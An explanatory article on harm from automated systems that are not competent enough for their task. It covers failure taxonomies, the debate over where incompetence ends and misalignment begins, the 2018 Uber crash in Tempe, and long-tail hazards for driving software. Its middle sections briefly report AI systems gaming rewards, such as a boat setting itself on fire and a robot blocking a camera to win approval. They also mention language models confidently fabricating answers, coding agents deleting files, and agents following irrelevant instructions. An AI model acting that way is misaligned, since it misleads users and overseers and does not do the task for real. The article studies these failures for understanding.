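# Harm from automated systems that are not competent enough for their task

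## What does it mean for an automated system to cause harm through incompetence?

A competence failure is harm that occurs because an automated system could not reliably do the task people deployed it for. Nobody has to intend the harm, and the system does not have to pursue any aim of its own. For example, Google processed search queries with a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text, and the model handled negation poorly. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) report in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that a search for what to do during a seizure returned advice on what not to do.

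Automated systems can also cause harm through misalignment, misuse or mechanical breakdown. A misaligned system competently pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire because this earned points. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm, such as by imitating someone's voice in a scam call. In a mechanical breakdown, a physical part fails. For example, a car's software may command full braking, but the car keeps moving because the brake line has burst.

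Real events can combine mechanical failure with incompetence. In one of Arnold and Toner's hypothetical scenarios, a windstorm damages sensors at a chemical plant, the control software keeps reporting that conditions are safe, and chlorine escapes through the open vents. The sensor damage was mechanical, but a more competent controller would have detected that its readings no longer made sense.

### The driving task and its vocabulary

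Driving is a useful main example because engineers usually divide it into stages. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw measurements. Perception software groups the measurements into objects and classifies each as a car, cyclist, pedestrian or something else. Prediction software estimates each object's path over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a route and speed that avoid those paths, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

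Errors travel down this chain. If the classifier labels a cyclist as a fixed object, the prediction software assigns it no movement, and the planner may send the car into the space the cyclist is about to enter, even though every later stage worked as designed. Some developers instead train a single neural network to go from raw input to final output. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) observes that this end-to-end training often improves performance but makes a system's decisions harder to interpret, because the system no longer has separate modules.

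SAE International, an engineering society, sorts vehicles into six levels by how much of the driving the machine does. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. A Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the system drives and the person may look away, but must take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within its stated conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5, at least under stated conditions.

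A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed it. The ODD partly determines what counts as a failure. If snow lies outside a driverless taxi's ODD, the taxi has not failed at its task when it stays parked in a snowstorm, but it has failed if it doesn't recognise the snow and drives on.

A hazard detector can fail by missing a real hazard or by raising a false alarm, responding to one that does not exist. False alarms can also cause harm, since a car that brakes hard when there is no hazard may be hit from behind. Arnold and Toner imagine a taxi fleet whose software brakes for any human face near the windscreen. When city buses start to carry concert advertisements with Bruce Springsteen's face on them, the taxis brake for the advertisements and thousands of collisions follow.

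Engineers trade one error against the other by setting a threshold. Suppose the software assigns probability p to the hazard being real, a miss does harm M, and a false alarm does harm F. Braking has the lower expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds one in a thousand. But the road ahead is clear nearly all the time, so a threshold that low can cause many needless stops. Raising the threshold would reduce those stops but increase misses, so reducing both errors requires a better detector.

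Detectors also get worse when circumstances change. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Some shift is unavoidable because, as Leech and colleagues point out, developers train systems on past data and deploy them in the present. They add that modern learning algorithms tend to be overconfident even on inputs from the same source as their training data, so a detector's success rate can fall without its confidence scores falling too.

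Expected harm is the sum over possible outcomes of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. A system certain to injure 1,000 people in a year and a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a million both have an expected harm of 1,000 injuries. However, the first produces plenty of evidence about its faults, while the second will probably produce none.

### Sorting the failures

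Raji and colleagues provide the most detailed classification of competence failures. They started with a repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, compiled with help from journalism professionals, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They then tagged the cases repeatedly, merging and regrouping the tags until four groups remained.

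The first group is impossible tasks. Some are impossible in concept, such as inferring "criminality" from a photograph of a face, because a face contains no information about it. Researchers at Harrisburg University claimed to do this in 2020. Others are impossible in practice. Predictive policing would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but police data record what victims report and where officers patrol.

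Engineering failures arise while developers build the system. The design may be wrong for the purpose. When the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams for others, it classified 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began to cancel visas on that basis. Experts disputed the method's error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. The threshold problem described for driving also applies here, since a procedure that puts catching cheats first will accuse more honest candidates. A sound design may also be poorly executed. Idaho's formula for disability assistance relied on records so faulty that its developers had discarded two-thirds of them. Or the product may lack a safeguard against a foreseeable error. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that users could silence with a wave of the hand, and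 the company found in testing that other movements could switch it off by accident.

Some failures appear only after a system is deployed. They include failures caused by distribution shift, by deliberate attempts to fool the system, and by uses its designers did not plan for. For example, police in Las Vegas ran facial recognition on unsuitable images in almost half of one year's searches. Deliberate attacks resemble misuse, but misuse requires a system that works, whereas a person who defeats a face detector with a printed mask is exploiting a weakness in it.

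The last group, communication failures, covers false or misleading claims about what a system can do. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-matching service at its default setting and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but its marketing had used 80% or 85%.

A repository of this kind shows how varied the failures are, but it gives little evidence of how common each one is, because it includes only the failures that reporters noticed and doesn't count the systems that worked.

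Arnold and Toner distinguish three types of failure. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected input makes the system malfunction, as with the face on the bus. In a specification failure, the system follows a rule that captures only part of what people want. In their imagined example, power-plant software maximises profit during a heatwave and wrecks the turbines because nobody included wear and tear in the calculation. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. The scenarios are invented, though most draw on real incidents, so they illustrate how such failures happen but are not evidence of how often they do.

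The two schemes partly overlap. CSET's robustness failures correspond roughly to failures after deployment in the scheme of Raji and colleagues, and its assurance failures to missing safeguards. Specification failures, such as the burning boat, include bad design but also some cases of misalignment. CSET's types describe how a system behaves in operation, so they have no obvious place for an impossible task or a false sales claim. Raji and colleagues also include the decisions to build and sell the product.

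Broad surveys of AI risk differ on whether to treat incompetence as a separate category. Leech and colleagues do so in their review of ten "hard problems" for a research programme called AI2050. Their second problem concerns worst-case performance and the prevention of "harm caused by incompetent systems", and their third concerns the alignment of competent ones. They concede that alignment can also be viewed as a kind of robustness problem. The earlier *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) does not make this distinction. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour, including cases in which designers specify the wrong objective. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) also groups product functionality issues with loss of control under malfunctions, and lists malicious use separately.

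### Where incompetence ends and misalignment begins

In 2022, Raji and colleagues thought the fear of losing control over very capable AI was premature, because it assumes the industry can already make systems carry out any clearly stated objective. The blogger Ozy Brennan, in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, rejects the inference that clumsy systems are safe. Language models often state invented facts with confidence, which Brennan considers misalignment because training rewards guesses, which are sometimes right, and does not reward an honest "I don't know". The model is able to say that it doesn't know, and Brennan also claims that its internal activity during a fabrication resembles its activity during a lie. Brennan applies the same reasoning to flattery and to coding agents that delete files.

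One reader objected that by this standard any deviation from ideal behaviour, including an ordinary software bug, would count as an alignment problem. The reader argued that alignment became worth studying because it referred to a new kind of risk, in which a machine behaves as if it were actively hostile.

Experiments give Brennan partial support. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested the model Qwen3-32B on each question several times and counted a question as solvable if the model was right more than half the time. The model answered questions it could not solve in 20% of cases and refused ones it could solve in 3.4%. Random uncertainty would not produce such one-sided errors. But Brennan's argument also requires that the model could have told the two kinds of question apart, which these figures do not establish. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether AI agents ask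 for help when they should, classified more than 3,600 failures and simply counted fabrication as an alignment failure. A language model did the classifying, and its high agreement score measures how consistent it was with itself across runs.

Other researchers have tried to measure ability and alignment separately. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents on tasks that contained both useful cues and irrelevant instructions. Many agents acted on both, and the most capable model, GPT-5.5, scored comparatively low on keeping to the user's task. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested 14 models on a shopping task. All of them carried it out almost equally well, but their scores for working out which task the user wanted varied nearly threefold. On two harder sets of tasks, a component unrelated to capability accounted for 39% of the variation in alignment between models.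 These results show that a system skilled at a task may still not do the task the user wants. They don't settle where incompetence ends and misalignment begins, though, because working out what somebody wants is itself an ability.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the system "knew". A mistake is a harmful output whose consequences the system did not know about, and misalignment is knowing action against the developer's intent. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to cover any cause that the system could in principle predict, which must therefore lie in the system or its training, even if the system could never state it. A joke about death made to a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral. A loan model that disproportionately rejects minority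 applicants is misaligned, because the bias lies within the model. Many people would call that model a bad predictor, so this definition counts much ordinary incompetence as misalignment.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) replace the question about knowledge with one they can measure, which is whether a model goes wrong in the same way each time. They give a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the consistent part, such as always choosing the same wrong option, and variance is the scatter between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error error-incoherence, and it runs from 0 (every error is consistent) to 1 (every error is scattered).

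For four models or model families from 2025, the share of error that came from scatter rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Averaging several attempts reduced the scatter in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change the bias, and an agent acting in the world often cannot go back and try again. Hägele and colleagues liken scattered errors to industrial accidents and consistent ones to misalignment. But consistent errors can also come from inability. For example, a skin-cancer app trained mainly on light skin will repeatedly miss tumours on dark skin. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers and, in their view, no serious flaw in the objective, so their results cannot show how often wrong objectives cause harm elsewhere.

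Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to the word "accident" in discussions of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable. He argues that the word suggests an unpredictable event when the danger was obvious and people neglected it, and that it absolves those who built or deployed the system. He prefers to speak of structural risk, a term that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe used in 2019 for the ways technology changes the conditions under which people act, for instance by increasing competition.

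Several readers replied that an accident is unintended but can still be someone's fault. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger agreed but worried that such language suggests developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less so. The 737 MAX also illustrates his concern, since Arnold and Toner attribute its two crashes to haste in competing with Airbus. Calling something a competence failure describes what went wrong in the machine, but negligence or commercial pressure may still explain why the machine was in service. For example, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, US investigators cited the company's inadequate safety culture as well as the technology.

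### A test, and a case it does not settle

One way to distinguish incompetence from misalignment is to test whether the system could have succeeded with the abilities it had. A tester can reword the instructions, allow several attempts, or give the system a little further training towards the right behaviour, without adding new sensors or information. The failure was one of competence if the system still fails after these changes, whereas success shows that it had the ability and points to misalignment as the cause of the original failure.

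The test handles many cases well. For example, no rewording helps a camera-based detector that cannot pick out a dark shape at night. Whether a fabricated answer counts as incompetence depends on the task. If the task was to give the correct answer, the model could not do it, so the failure is incompetence. If the task was to answer or else admit ignorance, the model may well have been able to do it, in which case Brennan is right.

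Brennan's main example is harder to classify. A military drone shoots a child who is wearing a hat. In its training data, all the soldiers wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded, so it learned to fire at people in hats. Brennan calls this misalignment because the drone aims well, and better aim would only make it deadlier. But the drone could also be described as a classifier that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. If it never learned any feature except the hat, it could not have spared the child even if it had been trying to, so by the test the failure is one of competence. Further training on bareheaded soldiers and civilians in hats might correct the problem, but that would not show which description is right, because the training could be teaching a new skill or redirecting an old one.

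The difficulty also arises with real systems. Leech and colleagues describe a robot that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp a ball, using approval from people who watched through a fixed camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and was easier to learn. It was competent at winning approval but could not pick up the ball. Whether it would have succeeded if it had tried its best depends on how much retraining the tester allows before counting the result as a different robot.

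## How did a self-driving car detect a pedestrian and still hit her?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system (ADS). The system was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software did not plan to slow down for her until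 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car was operating in conditions its automated driving system was designed to handle. Uber allowed testing at up to 45 mph on mapped urban roads, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Investigators found no mechanical defect, and the driving system reported no sensor failure.

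### The last six seconds

The car carried a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then assigned the object a likely goal based on the label, and used that goal and the object's earlier positions to forecast its path. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's recordings.

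| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
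| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

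The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed before the emergency because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not because it had reacted to Herzberg.

### Why the software forecast the wrong path

The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. This is usually correct, but Herzberg was walking across the lanes, so both labels led it to predict a path at right angles to her real one.

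Labelling the woman a pedestrian would not have solved the problem by itself, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a pedestrian's path from their measured speed and direction, but only if it kept applying the same label. Uber had prepared its human operators for jaywalkers better than it had prepared the software. The operators' training included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and several of them told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests.

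The changing labels caused further errors because the software discarded an object's tracking history (its earlier positions) whenever it relabelled the object. One position gives no direction of travel, so after most of the changes the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had some history again, but it combined this with the goal of travelling along the lane. In the 1.7 seconds after the first detection, Herzberg walked from the left-turn lanes into the lane beside the car's, so keeping her positions from that time would have been enough to show that she was crossing the road.

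The software also treated every "other" object as stationary, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane and labelled "other", so the software planned to pass her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, towards the space the car was about to use, and 0.3 seconds later the plan became impossible.

It is less clear why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk, and in another to the general difficulty of identifying objects. If the classifier could not recognise a person pushing a bicycle, programming the software to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks would not have helped unless the classifier also improved.

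### Could the car have stopped?

Uber limited the ADS's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g). It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³, so braking had to build up gradually.

The car was travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 m/s. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have stopped in v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres. At its original speed, it covered that distance in 1.4 seconds.

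The jerk limit increased the stopping distance. Braking would take 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, during which the car would slow by ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travel 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6, or about 26 metres. Stopping from the remaining 15.1 m/s would take another 15.1²/(2 × 7), or about 16 metres. The total is about 42 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at its original speed.

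When the car first detected Herzberg, it had more than twice the distance it needed to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact it was still about 48 metres away, so with a correct forecast it could have stopped within Uber's braking limits. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was only about 22 metres away, and stopping at 7 m/s² would have taken 27 metres even if it had braked immediately. Police tests showed that the SUV could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which would have shortened the stopping distance to about 21 metres, but after a delay of even a tenth of a second it could not have stopped in time.

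Uber had added a further delay of one second before the software braked in an emergency, which the company defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required exceeding its limits on braking or jerk. During this second, called "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software would brake up to its limits, but only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

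Braking immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact could have reduced the impact speed by an amount that depends heavily on the jerk limit. With Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, the car would have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. After the one-second delay for action suppression, braking at 7 m/s² could have removed only about 3 mph. The rule against braking to lessen an impact made little difference by itself in this crash, because the delay had already used nearly all the remaining time.

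Volvo's own emergency braking might have responded better than Uber's system. The XC90 came with a system that could warn the driver of a pedestrian and brake automatically, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system (ADS) was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands from the two systems.

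After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. In 17, Volvo's braking system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo rated the system's pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed when braking would have begun. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

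### Choosing between misses and false alarms

Uber introduced action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms would cause its experimental ADS to make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, which can be dangerous, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these 25 followed needless braking, so the figures do not show how serious the false-alarm problem was.

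Under the decision rule from the previous section, the car brakes when p, the probability of a real hazard, exceeds a threshold that depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

Suppose the software flags 1,110 possible emergencies. In 1,000 of them the probability of a real hazard is 0.1%, in 100 it is 5%, and in 10 it is 80%, so on average these groups contain one, five and eight real hazards. The table compares three thresholds for braking, first without a supervisor and then with one who catches 95% of the hazards that the software misses.

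| Brake when p is at least | False alarms | Misses by the software | Cost without a supervisor | Cost with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,096 | 0 | 1,096 | 1,096 |
| 5% | 97 | 1 | 197 | 102 |
| 80% | 2 | 6 | 602 | 32 |

Raising the threshold from 5% to 80% prevents 95 false alarms but adds five misses. Without a supervisor, this triples the total cost. With a supervisor who catches 95% of misses, each miss costs only 5 units on average, so the higher threshold is better. The best threshold therefore depends on how reliably the supervisor pays attention. If a company sets the threshold at 80% because it expects that catch rate, but the supervisor is looking at a phone and catches none of the misses, the total cost is 602 units instead of the expected 32.

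Action suppression delayed the car's response instead of raising the probability threshold, but it involved a similar trade-off. Waiting a second gives the software more evidence and can prevent a false alarm, and it adds little risk if the hazard is still far away. In Tempe, the car was only 1.2 seconds from impact. Earlier recognition would also have let the car respond to weaker evidence, because braking gently from 80 metres away is less likely to cause a collision if the hazard turns out not to exist.

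### The operator and the company

A camera inside the car recorded the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and was on the same section of road during an earlier lap. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last time began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

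Records from a video-streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which operators used to report unusual events, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Marc Green writes that she said she was using the messaging app Slack for work.

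The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided her or reduced the force of the impact. Investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than in the car's video, where she becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 194 metres away. Because the officer was taking part in a visibility test, the result shows that the road was bright enough to see her, but not how quickly an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

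Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention when people supervise a system that usually works. Uber had also removed a safeguard against complacency, the second person in each test car. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars, and introduced the tablet to make recording easier. The remaining operator now occasionally had to look away from the road to use it.

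Uber had cameras that could have revealed phone use, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says that Uber's self-driving group had a technical system-safety team but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

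The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized Uber's role more. The trade magazine ISHN quotes him as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

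Green objects that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis. He argues that if people inevitably lose attention when they supervise a reliable system, the cause lies with those who created the situation. Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than an operator with a few seconds to react. He suspects the NTSB calls whatever happened last before a crash the "probable cause", and he thinks prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez. He also considers Herzberg's behaviour a major cause, and probably the main one.

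Green is right that the statement of probable cause does not mention the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, criticises Uber in a separate finding for not managing the risk from this limitation. Green's argument that Vasquez could expect a timely request to take over, as in a Level 3 car, is weaker, because Uber's procedures required her to watch the road continuously with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. Her failure to do so helps explain why nobody intervened, but she did not cause the software failure that made intervention necessary.

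### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then its software kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could remain on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

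Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. It created a separate safety department and began work on a formal safety management system, which it expected to complete by 2024. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that the company also promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information.

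Uber tested a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. It told the NTSB that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The software then predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Uber. If this is correct, the original sensors had collected enough information to prevent the crash. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers had already studied, and the new version contained other changes. The result does not show which change made the difference, or how well the software would handle a different pedestrian.

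Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from the Tempe car's speed, so the software has more time to check a possible hazard before it must brake hard.

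## Why does driving software fail in rare situations, and why do fixes not always hold?

After the crash in Tempe, Uber changed its software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Engineers can often fix a fault like this once they know about it, but there are more kinds of unusual situations on the road than any company has encountered. A car may come across a loose horse, a traffic light that has almost gone out, or a police car weaving across a freeway to slow the traffic behind it. Engineers call these situations the long tail, because each kind is rare but together they are common.

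### How long would it take to repair everything?

Suppose a driving system cannot handle 1,000 kinds of hazard, and its cars meet each kind once per 100 million miles on average. The cars then meet one of these hazards every 100,000 miles on average. Suppose also that the company perfectly fixes the software's handling of each kind as soon as one of its cars has met it.

If the encounters happen independently and at random, the probability that the fleet has not yet met a particular kind after m miles is e^(−m/100,000,000). After 50 million miles this is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so the company has repaired about 393 of the 1,000 kinds and about 607 remain. Its cars now meet one of those every 100,000,000/607 miles, or about every 165,000 miles, compared with every 100,000 miles before the 393 perfect repairs.

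| Miles driven | Kinds not yet repaired | Miles between unrepaired hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 905 | 111,000 |
| 50 million | 607 | 165,000 |
| 100 million | 368 | 272,000 |
| 230 million | 100 | 1 million |
| 500 million | 7 | 15 million |

Progress would be much faster if the same danger came from a few common hazards. Ten kinds of hazard that each occur once per million miles also produce one encounter every 100,000 miles. After 50 million miles, the probability that the fleet has never encountered a given kind is e^(−50), or practically zero. Two systems with the same failure rate today can therefore improve at very different speeds.

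A large fleet covers these distances quickly. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of the robotaxi company Waymo in October 2025, it put the company's driving at about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). At that rate, 50 million miles take about six months. In the example, the fleet would start with 20 dangerous encounters a week and have 12 a week after six months. If the company then made its fleet five times as large, the number would rise to about 60 a week, even though each mile had become safer. Waymo reportedly plans an expansion of that size, to 20,000 cars, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

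The example leaves out some factors that would improve the results and some that would worsen them. Real hazards differ in frequency, so a fleet meets the most common ones first and the early repairs help most. One repair may also cover several kinds of hazard. But changes in roads and vehicles create new kinds, and some repairs fail. If only four in five repairs work and nobody notices the failures, the interval after 50 million miles is about 146,000 miles instead of 165,000.

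Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, a company may never reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing each failure. Its cars would also need to detect when they were facing something new and respond cautiously.

### Why a model can be confident about something new

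Perception models learn from labelled examples and are most reliable on inputs that resemble them. A rare hazard is an extreme case of distribution shift, because the training data may contain no examples of it. Even then, the model's confidence may not fall, because of how a classifier calculates it.

A typical classifier gives each label a score s. It then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing e^s for each label by the sum of e^s over all the labels. The probabilities add up to 1, so they measure only how well one label fits compared with the others. Suppose a classifier has labels only for vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, and a horse walks into the road. The horse has legs and no wheels, so the three labels might receive scores of 1, 2 and 6. The probability of "pedestrian" is then e^6/(e^1 + e^2 + e^6), or about 98%. It is high because the horse looks even less like a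 vehicle or a bicycle. If the prediction software relies on the label, it may predict that the horse will move at the speed of a person.

Many neural networks can become more confident as an object becomes stranger, because the gap between the scores for two labels can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data in a particular direction. With two labels and a gap of d, the confidence in the higher-scoring label is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 3 gives a confidence of 95%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%.

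Researchers have developed many methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, which they call out-of-distribution detection. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a popular family of these methods measures something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Some methods flag an input when the classifier is unsure of the label. But a classifier may be unsure about a familiar object, such as a cyclist half hidden by a van, and sure about an unfamiliar one, such as a horse. Other methods flag an input when its features, as the classifier represents them, are far from those of the training examples. But the classifier learned those features to separate its own labels, so one trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that happens to have a feature separating cats from dogs.

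Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on examples of unusual inputs do not solve this problem, because the classifier still sorts inputs into known categories rather than judging whether they are unfamiliar. They also find limitations in methods that use a model of the data to estimate how probable an input is. Their criticism applies to recognising unfamiliar objects, which a car does not always need to do. Lidar, for example, can detect something solid in the lane even if the software cannot identify it.

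Even a good detector of unfamiliar objects would raise many false alarms, because such objects are rare. Suppose one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of familiar objects. Among a million objects, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so about 99% of its warnings are false. A car that braked hard at every warning would be dangerous, and one that only slowed down might be too slow to be useful.

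The car also needs to respond suitably once it has recognised the problem. Uber's software had a label for unknown objects but treated them as stationary. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). NHTSA opened an investigation that includes how the car was meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. Even if the car detected the child as soon as she appeared, it might have been going too fast for a street where children were likely to appear.

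### Waymo and the school buses

Alphabet's self-driving car company, Waymo, has repeatedly had to repair its software after its cars mishandled unusual traffic situations, and its recall filings describe several of these faults. A US company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can usually fix the defect with a software update. Waymo also writes the filings, so the causes listed are the company's own diagnosis.

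US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta. On 10 December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars.

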